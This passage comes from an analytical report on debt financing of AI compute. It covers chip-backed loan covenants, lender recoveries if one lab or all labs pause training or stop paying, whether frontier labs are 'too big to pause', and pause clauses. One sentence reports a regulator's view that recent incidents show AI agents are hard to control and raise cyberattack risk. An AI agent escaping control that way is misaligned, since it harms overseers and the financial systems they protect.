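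The training pause slightly improves the lenders' position, because the subsidiary spends less on electricity. The other two cases leave the subsidiary with the same amount of cash, but it can sue the lab only in the last one.

Suppose the lab lets the first contract expire and nobody else rents the chips:

1. In July the test covers two good months and one bad one. Income after running costs is $195 million against debt payments of $150 million, a ratio of 1.3. The subsidiary has broken its covenant, although the lab has paid every bill.
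2. The subsidiary is also $15 million short of July's debt payment. Its $70 million reserve could cover the gap for more than four months, but it must keep refilling the reserve.
3. The parent steps in. To keep the ratio at 1.35, it has to put in $32.5 million a month on average, and it no longer receives the $30 million surplus. The parent is $62.5 million a month worse off, or $750 million a year.
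4. After the cutoff date, the parent can repair the covenant in only three months out of four. In the fourth, lenders can demand full repayment.

The lenders might prefer to wait. If they accepted the $35 million a month that the subsidiary could still pay, with interest at about 8.3% a year, the subsidiary would owe about $420 million when the second contract ended. Recovering that balance would then depend on what the chips were worth after three more years.

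A new customer could solve the problem. The subsidiary could make its debt payments if that customer paid 40% of the old price, but it would need 75% to satisfy the covenant. Such a customer might be easy to find if only one lab had cut back.

Among CoreWeave's chip loans, DDTL 5.5 is the most exposed to an expiry like this. It is the first to outlast its customer contracts, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Its covenants may differ from those of DDTL 5.0, though.

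### What the blacked-out passages hide

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement refers to separate order forms, which set its fees and the dates for particular capacity. If an order form conflicts with the main agreement, the order form takes precedence, so one could include a right to pause payments that does not appear in the published text. The terms of OpenAI's larger March 2025 agreement could differ, as could those of CoreWeave's agreements with Microsoft and Meta.

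Several blacked-out passages would affect how much lenders could recover:

- how long OpenAI has to catch up on missed payments before CoreWeave can terminate
- what happens after OpenAI warns that it may run out of money
- how much it owes if CoreWeave terminates for nonpayment.

The agreement also caps each side's liability, and the amount is blacked out. The cap doesn't limit ordinary fees, but the termination payment comes under a different section, so it is unclear whether the cap applies to it.

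Outsiders know little about Oracle's leases, and only an unnamed source has said that Oracle can't terminate its New Mexico lease. Anthropic's prospectus summarizes large commitments, but the summary could omit an exception for government orders or a covenant in a bank agreement.

OpenAI's agreement allows CoreWeave to tell its institutional lenders about the contract if they need to know and keep it confidential. Holders of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds may not have the same information, so if OpenAI announced a long pause, they might have to decide whether to sell without knowing if OpenAI could stop paying.

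## One lab pausing against all labs pausing

If a lab stops paying and no guarantor covers the debt, lenders depend on what someone else will pay for the chips, the building and the power connection. Other AI companies are the most likely customers, and they can rent what the lab gave up if it alone has halted. If every lab has halted, lenders may find almost nobody to rent to.

### Why forced sales fetch low prices

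Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, explained why a distressed company often sells its assets for less than they are worth in their best use. Many assets are useful only within one industry, so the buyers who would pay most are the seller's rivals. But whatever hurt the seller has often hurt its rivals too, so they may be unable to raise the money. The asset then goes to an outsider, which pays less because it is worse at running the asset or judging its condition.

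Suppose a bankrupt airline sells a jet that would be worth $50 million to a healthy rival. If two rivals have cash, they will bid the price up to nearly $50 million. If a recession has left every airline short of money, the highest bidder may be an investor with no pilots or routes, who offers $30 million. The bankrupt airline's creditors then recover about $20 million less for the same jet because its rivals couldn't bid more.

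Shleifer and Vishny count this as a cost of borrowing, even for a company that is doing well today. They use it to explain why the amount of debt companies can carry differs between industries and changes over the business cycle.

*Asset Redeployability* (Welch and colleagues, 2021) describes how a company's expected cost of bankruptcy rises when its rivals borrow more, because indebted rivals can't afford to buy the assets it would have to sell. By that logic, a loan made to CoreWeave in 2024 became riskier as Oracle and SpaceX took on debt, even though CoreWeave paid on time.

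### What other companies could use

AI chips are specialized in this sense. Any company that trains or runs AI models can use an Nvidia chip, but a steelmaker has no use for 50,000 of them.

A large cluster also needs skilled operators. Data center chips fail at a rate of about 9% a year, according to McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*. At that rate, a 50,000-chip cluster would have about 4,500 failures a year. McNulty reports that a June 2025 loan gave xAI's lenders the right to take over its Colossus cluster near Memphis and rent it to other AI companies until they were repaid. SpaceX has since repaid that debt, so the lenders, a group of credit funds, never had to run the 200,000-chip cluster.

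The building suits any large cloud company, but few others need its heavy cooling and wiring. The power connection has the most possible users, since a factory could take over the site for its electricity. In the newsletter post *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, Feeley (2026) expects that when neoclouds restructure their debts, most of the recoverable value will be in sites with working power, and chips will be priced like inventory.

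### What older chips earn

Rents for Nvidia's H100 have gone through a boom, a slump and a recovery since the chip arrived in March 2023. They started at about $4.70 an hour per chip and soon passed $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*. No lab had paused by October 2025, but Feeley reports that an index of short-term H100 rents kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis was by then about 57% below its level in the second half of 2023.

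| Date | Kind of price | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Early rentals, at the peak | Over $8 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| October 2026 | On demand, from the neocloud Nebius | $4.50 |

The two contract prices come from IntuitionLabs' *cloud gpu rental prices comparison*, and the last from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. On-demand rental costs more than a one-year contract, so the last two rows overstate the recovery. Still, there was a shortage in the spring, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

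By late October, H100 rents were 35% higher than in January, and rents for the newer H200 were 160% higher, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The data came from Ornn Data through Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% and 143% from the same data. iXBT's figures probably measure how far rents stood above a schedule on which chips lose value evenly over six years, because Asianet Newsable gives 143% as the top of the range for that measure.

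The rent a lender could get would have depended heavily on when it needed a new customer. iXBT reports that H100 rents fell to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter. Lenders who had to find a new customer then would have received little more than half of October's rent.

Evidence on resale prices is thinner. An anonymous web page, *gpu depreciation*, puts used servers with eight H100s at $150,000 to $180,000 in both 2024 and 2025, against more than $300,000 new. It estimates that the older A100 lost about 20% of its value a year. In September 2026 a seller in China quoted 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that rented for at most 85,000 yuan a month in the Yangtze River Delta, according to *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* from SMM, a Chinese price-reporting service. Even at that top rent, a buyer would need 40 months to recover the price,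 before paying for electricity. SMM cautions that one quote can't represent the market.

CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 lenders would break even if chips lost about 29% of their value a year, so they would be safer at a 20% annual loss than at the 40% used in earlier examples. But all these prices come from years when labs were competing for chips.

### One lab gives back 50,000 chips

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, which gave the market a small test of what happens when one lab leaves. SpaceX began offering the chips to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, roughly 23% below the going rate, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026). SpaceX also cut rents on small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12.

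CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) noted that neither company had confirmed the non-renewal. If customers rented every chip all the time, the cluster would bring in about $2.2 billion a year at $5 an hour per chip, and about $650 million more at the going rate.

IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said Anthropic would very probably rent more computing power from SpaceX. He said rents were rising for large, complete clusters suited to training and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips. New Street Research, an analysis firm, also saw no collapse in rents and thought SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid.

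The discount might have been smaller a few months earlier, when Microsoft, the healthy rival in Shleifer and Vishny's terms, took the expansion space at Abilene that lenders would not finance for Oracle. By November, Microsoft was cutting its neocloud suppliers to a few and had chosen not to renew a deal with Oracle, according to CNBC reporting cited in Waters's *The Pump Before the Dump* (2026). On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers.

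### What lenders would recover on one loan

This example compares the two situations using invented amounts but rent discounts from the market. A neocloud's subsidiary owes its lenders $1 billion over the next three years, including interest. Its only customer, a lab, rents its chips for $600 million a year. Electricity, the building and staff cost $150 million a year, or $100 million while the chips are idle.

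The lab stops paying, and the lenders take over the chips and look for a new customer. They rent the chips out for the rest of the three years and then sell them.

1. If only this lab has halted, the chips are idle for three months, and the lenders pay $25 million to keep the site going.
2. A new customer pays 23% less than the old one, the discount SpaceX offered. That is $462 million a year, or $312 million after running costs.
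3. Over the remaining two years and nine months, the lenders collect $858 million.
4. They sell the chips for $200 million. In total they have $1.033 billion, enough to cover the debt.

If every lab stopped paying, the lenders might need a year to find a customer, accept a 57% discount (the fall in H100 rents between 2023 and 2025) and sell the chips for only $50 million. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time and then all together.

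| | Months idle | Rent discount | Chips sell for | Lenders collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab halts | 3 | 23% | $200 million | $1.033 billion |
| Longer search | 12 | 23% | $200 million | $724 million |
| Lower rent | 3 | 57% | $200 million | $472 million |
| Lower sale price | 3 | 23% | $50 million | $883 million |
| All labs halt | 12 | 57% | $50 million | $166 million |

How much lenders recover depends most on the new rent. Running costs do not fall with the rent, so a customer who pays 57% less leaves the lenders with 76% less after costs. With three months' idle time and a $200 million sale, lenders get all their money back if the new rent is at most 25% below the old one. SpaceX's discount was just inside that limit.

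In the worst case, the lenders would sell the chips at once if anyone offered more than $166 million. A cloud company with plenty of cash might make such an offer and store the chips until demand returned. Lenders can also wait, though the chips would keep aging. Chicago Booth points out that many AI lenders do not rely heavily on short-term funding the way banks did in 2008, so fewer of them would have to sell in a bad month.

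### Could a shared pause keep chips valuable?

The worst case in the table assumes that demand for chips collapses when all the labs halt. A pause in training alone might not cause that collapse if, as GlobalCapital argued, a growing number of customers kept using the existing models.

A shared pause might even help the owners of older chips. Until late 2025, most observers expected H100 rents to fall steeply as Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis. If labs stopped ordering new chips for training, fewer would reach the market, and installed chips would face less competition. Suppose the lenders in the example need six months to find a customer, the rent falls by only 10%, and the chips sell for $350 million because no better ones have replaced them. The lenders then collect about $1.28 billion, more than they would if one lab halted.

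Several things make this outcome less likely, at least in the first year:

- Training and research probably take up most of a lab's computing, so if every lab moved its training chips to serving customers in the same month, there would be far more capacity for sale than buyers wanted.
- Much of today's AI use is free, as GlobalCapital's column concedes. Free users would fill the chips without paying the rent.
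- If Musk is right about the market, the high rents are for clusters large enough to train on. A training pause would remove the reason to pay extra for them, and their owners might have to rent them out in small pieces at the lower price.

The market for small clusters also seems sensitive to modest amounts of new supply. SemiAnalysis estimates that Chinese companies rent about 300 megawatts of capacity from neoclouds in four Asian countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Rally After Sell-Off*. When the US moved to cut off those customers in November, used Blackwell systems appeared on the resale market in unusual numbers. If a lab with 3 gigawatts used two-thirds of it for training and research, halting all of that work would free 2 gigawatts, nearly seven times what the Chinese companies rent.

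Chip rents would probably fall at the start of a shared training pause and recover if demand from paying customers replaced the lost training demand. A lender whose customer contract ran for three more years could wait for the recovery, but one whose contract ended two months into the pause would have to accept whatever rent was available then.

### An agreement, an order or a loss of funding

All the leading labs could halt at once for quite different reasons, which lead to different outcomes for lenders.

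| Cause | Do labs keep paying? | Who could rent the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Labs agree to pause training | Yes, while their cash lasts | Companies that run existing models |
| A law forbids training | Yes, while their cash lasts | Companies that run existing models |
| A law shuts down the chips | Perhaps not, depending on the contract | Nobody the law covers |
| Investors stop funding the labs | No | Companies with other income |

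In an agreed pause, lenders would not need to sell anything at first, because the labs would still owe their fees. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta's contract should be fully repaid by 2032 without refinancing, according to Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026). For this loan, the chips' market value matters only if Meta stops paying.

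A legal order can affect lending before it takes effect. The November rules require US approval for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. They also give cloud providers 90 days to get licenses by showing that they do not serve restricted customers, such as those in China. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026) relays Financial Times and Bloomberg reports on the affected loans. Within days, lenders put on hold a $480 million loan for chips intended for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. A $6.6 billion loan to Bain Capital's Bridge Data Centers was under review, and one bank turned down a $372 million loan for a site serving Alibaba.

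Those lenders could still recover money because operators could sell their chips to Western buyers who were allowed to use them. A worldwide order would remove that option. Buildings can't be moved out of the region, so in a regional ban lenders on buildings could do worse than lenders on chips, even though chips age much faster.

A **loss of funding** comes closest to what Shleifer and Vishny described. Labs could not pay, and the neoclouds that might have taken their chips would be short of money too. In October, Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without large revenue from outside AI data centers. He was not neutral, since he had just borrowed $40 billion and could gain if smaller rivals failed, but CoreWeave's bond yields at the time support part of his claim.

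Suppliers' promises may also be worth less when funding is scarce. In November, Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion, according to Waters. The remaining commitments take effect only if the neocloud can finance and deploy the equipment, so a neocloud that had lost access to loans could not use them to get new loans. Broadcom's guarantees to Anthropic's lenders don't have this condition.

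Martina Raveni of the research firm GlobalData warns that if AI demand slows, losses could reach chip makers, neoclouds, customers and lenders at the same time, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026). She blames suppliers' support for neoclouds, which helps the neoclouds borrow and grow but ties the companies' losses together.

### Slowing down only together

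Anthropic and the lab leaders who backed Amodei's call want to slow down together, since a lab that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals. For lenders, a shared pause makes it less likely that any one lab runs out of money but makes the collateral worth less if one does. In the example, which is a rough guide, lenders lose $276 million if a lab pauses alone and fails, and they need a year to find a new customer. They lose $834 million if it fails during a shared pause and the worst assumptions hold. On these figures, a shared pause would be better for these lenders only if it made a payment halt less than a third as likely as a solo pause would.

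If a pause covered every serious competitor, customers would have nowhere better to go, and labs could well keep most of their revenue. A pause that covered only American labs might not protect that revenue, because customers could move to cheap Chinese models. Lenders would then face the risks of both kinds of pause, since the labs would be losing customers and the rivals that might have rented the labs' chips would have paused too.

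## Are frontier labs too big to pause?

If a shared pause left lenders with chips that nobody wanted to rent, governments might worry about the losses too. A bank is "too big to fail" if its collapse would do so much damage that the government feels it has to rescue it. By the same reasoning, labs would be too big to pause if halting their work hurt so many lenders and shareholders that nobody in charge would allow it. The argument has five steps:

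1. AI companies and their suppliers owe a very large amount of debt.
2. Much of it depends on payments from a few labs.
3. A pause would cause losses on that debt and on AI companies' shares.
4. The losses would spread to banks, pension funds and the wider economy.
5. Governments and company boards know this, so they will not let a pause happen.

The debt is large and depends on a few labs. OpenAI alone accounts for about half of Oracle's backlog. But lenders lose money only if payments stop, so the argument that labs are too big to pause is much weaker if a lab pauses training than if it stops paying.

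### Who makes the argument

Most published versions of this argument are about failure rather than a pause. In August 2026, Dow Jones' *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* reported that some investors and analysts expected the government to step in if hyperscalers had serious trouble raising money. James Pruskowski of Hennion & Walsh Asset Management compared AI to the US highway system and called it "too big to fail". Matt Brill of the asset manager Invesco disagreed, saying that "nothing is too big to fail" and that the main AI borrowers had excellent balance sheets.

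Bank of America analysts think investors already benefit from a kind of implicit backstop. The Federal Reserve set up programs to buy corporate bonds during the pandemic, and although they are now dormant, the Fed could revive them. The analysts believe this possibility has permanently lowered the extra yield on investment-grade bonds. The 2020 programs mainly helped companies that had investment-grade ratings before the pandemic, so if the Fed revived them on the same terms, they would probably help Oracle but not CoreWeave.

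David Sacks came closer to an argument about pausing when he warned in 2025 that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, but he did not say that the government should therefore stop labs from pausing.

The argument that frontier labs are too big to pause goes further than "too big to fail" because it also assumes that officials would allow work they considered dangerous in order to avoid financial losses. A government willing to rescue AI companies could instead order a pause and use public money to cover some of the losses.

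### What happened to the banks in 2008

Banks and investment banks paid for long-term loans and securities with borrowed money they had to repay within days or weeks. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, a money market fund that held $785 million of its debt could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds, which lent to other banks and companies. The Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG that week, and in October Congress authorized $700 billion for a wider rescue.

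AI debt has some of the same weaknesses as the banks. Many loans depend on a few companies, and outsiders can't easily see who would bear a loss. But a lab has no depositors, and a lender with a five-year chip loan can't demand early repayment while the borrower meets the loan's terms. Banks also had to keep processing payments and making loans every day, or other businesses would have stopped working. A lab that pauses training can keep serving its customers.

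A Bloomberg editorial republished by Advisor Perspectives says the dot-com bust of the early 2000s caused a fairly mild recession because it mostly hurt shareholders, who responded by spending less. It says the mortgage bust was far worse because financial institutions held investments on which a small rise in defaults caused enormous losses. The editorial describes Hyperion's risk as well spread, since Meta can afford its obligations and many bondholders are mutual funds. It identifies a greater risk in insurers that make private loans to hyperscalers, because some of them increasingly rely on short-term borrowing.

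### What lenders might lose

The best available estimate of lenders' losses is Stefan Hepp's stress test in the Chicago Booth article. Hepp assumed that investors became much more pessimistic about AI, which cut the value of AI-linked shares by $10 trillion to $14 trillion. He estimated that lenders would permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion.

Lenders would lose much less than shareholders because a fall in a company's share price does not stop it from paying its debts. Some loans would also be affected sooner than others. A loan against shares can go wrong immediately, as SoftBank's might, while a loan against chips is affected when lenders revalue the collateral. A project loan might go wrong only when the tenant weakens, the borrower breaks a covenant or the loan needs refinancing. Bonds issued by strong companies would mostly just fall in price.

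Hepp's range is about 6% to 13% of the $1.07 trillion of debt he mapped. OpenAI's partners owed about $96 billion in late 2025. If they had defaulted on all of it and lenders had lost 60%, the loss would have been about $58 billion, close to the bottom of the range. Losses at the top of the range would probably require several large tenants to fail.

Private credit funds and other specialized AI lenders would take the first losses. These would pass to the funds' investors, mainly pension plans and endowments, and to insurers owned by private equity firms. Banks would lose less because they mostly hold safer positions.

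The estimate has several limits:

- Hepp presents the fall in share prices as an illustration. He does not say how likely it is.
- His map of the debt is partly an estimate, and it has no figure for suppliers' guarantees.
- The debt has grown since he mapped it.
- He tested a loss of confidence in AI, which is different from a pause. If labs kept paying, lenders might lose much less than $60 billion even if shares fell as far as he assumed.

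The abstract of Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), describes how lenders could be hurt without a missed payment. Long-term contracts work as "quasi-credit" because companies can borrow against income they have not yet earned. For example, when a cloud company signs a $10 billion contract with a lab, the company's value rises and it borrows more to build another data center. If a pause made investors doubt that the lab would renew, the company's value would fall and it might be unable to refinance its loans. Companies that had to refinance during the pause would be in the most danger.

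### Could the losses reach banks?

One objection to the argument is that private funds exist to take risks like these. MoneyWeek's *An AI bust could hit private credit* suggests that losses on private credit probably wouldn't do much damage elsewhere, and that moving loans out of banks could even make defaults less harmful. According to Global Finance, most investors in credit funds can't withdraw their money until the fund matures, so these funds have no reason to sell loans in a hurry.

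Some funds do allow withdrawals, though. In April 2026, investors tried to withdraw more than $5 billion from two large Blue Owl funds, and Blue Owl limited withdrawals to 5%, according to Quartz (2026). The investors were worried mainly about loans to software companies. The limit kept the funds from having to sell loans cheaply, but an investor who needed cash would have had to sell something else. Econbrowser's *Private Credit, AI, and Financial Stability* (2025) quotes Viral Acharya, a finance professor at New York University, warning that private credit "has not yet been stress-tested".

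Banks also have indirect exposure. *Private Credit, SRTs and the Banking System* (Russo, 2026) models how losses could pass back and forth between banks and private credit funds through significant risk transfers (SRTs). The losses circulate because the funds borrow to invest in SRTs, and some promise withdrawals that they may struggle to pay.

In a simplified example, a bank pays a credit fund to cover the first $200 million of losses on its data center loans. The fund uses $80 million of its investors' money and borrows $120 million from a second bank. If the loans lose $200 million, the fund's investors lose their $80 million and the second bank could lose $120 million. The first bank is protected from those losses, but more than half of that risk is still in the banking system.

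Hedge funds may be a bigger danger than any of the loans. Fed governor Michael Barr said in November that he was "less concerned about direct losses" because AI debt was still limited, and more worried about investors who had borrowed to buy shares (Asianet Newsable, *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*). Hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, according to a Chinese summary of the Fed's November report (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值*).

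Suppose a hedge fund buys $400 million of AI shares with $100 million of its own money and $300 million of borrowed money. If the shares fall 10%, the fund loses $40 million, or 40% of its own money. Its lenders ask for more cash, so it sells shares, which pushes the price down further. A training pause could set off this kind of selling even if every lab paid its bills on time.

Markets had a partial test of this in November. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, lost more than $4 trillion of value in a week, though they later regained some of it. According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, the Bank of England found that hedge funds had made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. The fall in Hepp's scenario would be about three times as large. The Bank warned that a more severe shock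 could make investors sell other assets, including government bonds.

### What regulators have concluded

The Fed's November report says the links among AI companies, lenders and special financing vehicles "create vulnerabilities that necessitate close monitoring", according to Schroeder. But it also describes banks as strong, with near-record capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Large life insurers are more of a concern because their leverage (what they owe relative to their capital) is historically high.

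The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) says that the financing of AI is increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble more likely to spread through the financial system. The Bank puts hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). This roughly matches the Fed's count for a slightly different group of companies.

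The Bank of England also treats AI itself as a threat to financial stability. It says that more capable AI agents increase the risk of cyberattacks and other disruption, and that recent incidents have shown how hard agents are to control. A financial regulator could therefore have reasons both to support a pause and to fear one, because a successful attack on banks' payment systems might do more damage than losses on data center loans.

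In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published a bulletin on the industry's shift from cash to debt. The BIS warned that if a drop in AI investment were combined with a stock market crash, the spillovers "could be larger than previous booms suggest". The senators who wrote to the Financial Stability Oversight Council that month quoted this warning.

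The senators' letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published, describes how a crisis might unfold:

1. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave can't repay their debts, because they have no other profitable business.
2. Private credit funds and other lenders to neoclouds take losses.
3. Investors lower their expectations for the whole AI industry, and prices of shares and bonds fall.
4. Short-term lenders pull their money out of financial companies that hold a lot of AI debt.
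5. Those companies sell assets and lend less, which hurts businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

The fourth step is essential to a crisis like that of 2008, but there is little evidence for it, because many AI lenders do not depend heavily on short-term funding. Hepp expects losses to appear slowly, through failed refinancings, delayed projects and lower valuations.

The senators asked the council to open a formal investigation and confirm it by 13 February 2026. They wanted help from the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury office that can require financial companies to hand over data. The Fed's November report covers some of the same issues, but it is part of a regular twice-yearly review, not the investigation the senators requested.

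### Shares, pensions and growth

The effect on shareholders and the economy is a better reason to think that labs are too big to pause. Barr said that falling AI asset prices could slow growth because companies would invest less and people who had lost wealth would spend less, according to Richter (2026) in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*.

Economists often assume that people cut their yearly spending by two to four cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. At three cents, a $10 trillion fall in the value of shares would reduce spending by $300 billion a year, or about 1% of US economic output. Foreign investors own some of the shares, so the effect within the US would be smaller. But $300 billion a year is still more than twice Hepp's highest estimate of lenders' losses, and a pause could cause that drop in spending even if no borrower defaulted.

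Halving the five hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026 would take another $380 billion out of the economy, although chip factories abroad would bear some of the loss. A training pause would have a smaller effect at first, because signed contracts would continue.

Pension savers would lose money on their shares and, indirectly, on loans. The senators mention that New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans have invested in Blue Owl's $7 billion digital infrastructure fund. Savers as a group could easily bear the lenders' losses alone. Americans have more than $40 trillion in retirement accounts and pension plans, so even if all $140 billion of Hepp's upper estimate fell on them, they would lose about 0.35% of those savings, though some individual plans would lose a much larger share.

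As Wang and Chen (2026) note in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, the AI boom has also not involved the broad household borrowing seen in housing bubbles. People whose retirement accounts shrink may spend less, but they don't lose their homes as a result.

How far shares fell would depend on what investors thought the pause meant. If they believed it would delay all of a company's future profits by one year, and they required a 10% annual return, the company's value would fall by about 9%. Hepp's scenario would happen only if investors decided that AI would earn far less than they had hoped. A short pause with a clear end date is therefore much less dangerous to shareholders than an open-ended one, especially if all the labs take part and none loses customers to the others.

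Large losses could also happen without a pause. The research firm Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to earn healthy returns but may receive no more than $3.6 trillion, according to Mint. It thinks more than $4 trillion of asset value could be written down through 2032. If Gartner is right, keeping the labs running would not save all of these investments. But a government that ordered a pause might be blamed for the whole loss, including the part that would have happened anyway, which would give politicians a strong reason to avoid one.

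### What governments and boards have done

Governments have already restricted AI despite the debt, through the June order against Anthropic's models, the November chip rules for Southeast Asia and many local limits on data centers.

These cases show that officials will sometimes let particular lenders lose money, but not that a government would accept losses across the whole industry at once. The June order lasted only 18 days, and limits on new construction can help some lenders.

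The US government has also acted in ways that help AI borrowers. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent planned to buy more long-term government bonds, which could hold down interest rates for everyone. Brill told Dow Jones that he saw this as a kind of support, though not a bailout, and said, "The clear view is they want to win this AI arms race."

Boards are in a different position from governments. The pauses of 2026 showed that OpenAI and Anthropic can halt briefly despite their debts and commitments. In a long halt, a company's cash and income from other businesses would matter more than its size, so Meta could hold out more easily than OpenAI.

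### Pause clauses

Labs and their suppliers could make a pause cheaper by adding a pause clause to their contracts. The clause might let a lab pay less for a limited time, and in return the contract and the supplier's loan would both run longer. The example below uses invented amounts.

A lab pays a neocloud $100 million a month. The neocloud spends $20 million on running costs, pays its lenders $50 million ($40 million of principal and $10 million of interest), and keeps $30 million. It still owes the lenders $1.44 billion, and its chips are worth $2 billion. The lab then uses its clause to pause for a year, during which it pays only the interest and $10 million a month to maintain the idle chips.

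| After one year | No pause | Pause clause used |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has paid | $1.2 billion | $240 million |
| The neocloud owes its lenders | $960 million | $1.44 billion |
| The chips are worth (after losing 40%) | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Collateral compared with debt | $240 million more | $240 million less |

The lab keeps $960 million that it would otherwise have spent, but the lenders lose their cushion. They would probably ask for a higher interest rate, a smaller loan or a guarantee before agreeing to such a clause. They would also want to stop a lab from claiming a safety pause when it was really short of money, so the contract could require an independent evaluator or a regulator to confirm the reason for the pause.

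Oracle's New Mexico lease may contain a similar clause for power delays, since Oracle could reportedly postpone rent and pay for the full term later. The published agreement between OpenAI and CoreWeave has no such clause for a voluntary pause.

### Cash reserves

A lab with enough cash to keep making its payments while paused doesn't need a pause clause. Lenders or suppliers could require labs to hold a cash reserve, as some of CoreWeave's chip loans already require its subsidiaries to do.

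If OpenAI's commitments come to about $140 billion a year, a three-month reserve would be $35 billion. If investors expected a return 10 percentage points higher than the reserve earned in safe government debt, holding it would cost them about $3.5 billion a year.

Anthropic had far more than $35 billion after its share sale. By the earlier estimate, that was enough to pay its bills for almost two years with no revenue. But it raised the money to expand and could commit it to new contracts at any time. A reserve would make a pause easier only if the lab were required to keep it.

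### Disclosure and stress tests

Investors need to know which loans depend on the same lab to prepare for that lab to stop paying. Hepp wants pension funds and other investors to press fund managers for the names of the companies behind their loans. The Bloomberg editorial calls for the Financial Stability Oversight Council to collect data on where borrowing is concentrated. The Fed's November count was a start, but the summer's exemption of some data center debt from key securities rules was a setback.

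Hepp also wants boards to run stress tests that trace AI risk across all their investments, including shares, property, infrastructure and private loans. His own test doesn't include a pause. Including one would require several scenarios, because a training pause and a payment halt hurt different investors. The rent cuts in this table are the discount SpaceX offered in November 2026 and the fall in H100 rents between 2023 and 2025.

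| Scenario | Labs' payments | Rent from a new customer | Who might lose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs pause training for a year | Continue | Matters only where contracts end | Shareholders, and hedge funds that borrowed to buy shares |
| One lab stops paying | Stop at that lab | 23% lower | Shareholders and bondholders of its neocloud |
| All labs stop paying | Stop everywhere | 57% lower | Neoclouds' investors and junior lenders, then possibly banks |

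A test of banks alone would miss many of the losses, because private funds and insurers hold most of the riskier debt. Regulators would have to include those companies in the test and ask banks how much they had lent to them.

Regulators can also require banks to hold more capital, as the Bloomberg editorial recommends. This would help whether the losses came from a pause or from a shortage of customers. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank told reporters in November that preparing for a change in investors' mood about AI was "a very live part of our supervision". On the same day, the Bank announced plans to cut capital requirements for UK lenders. Bloomberg reported that the cut would free up about £100 billion for new lending.
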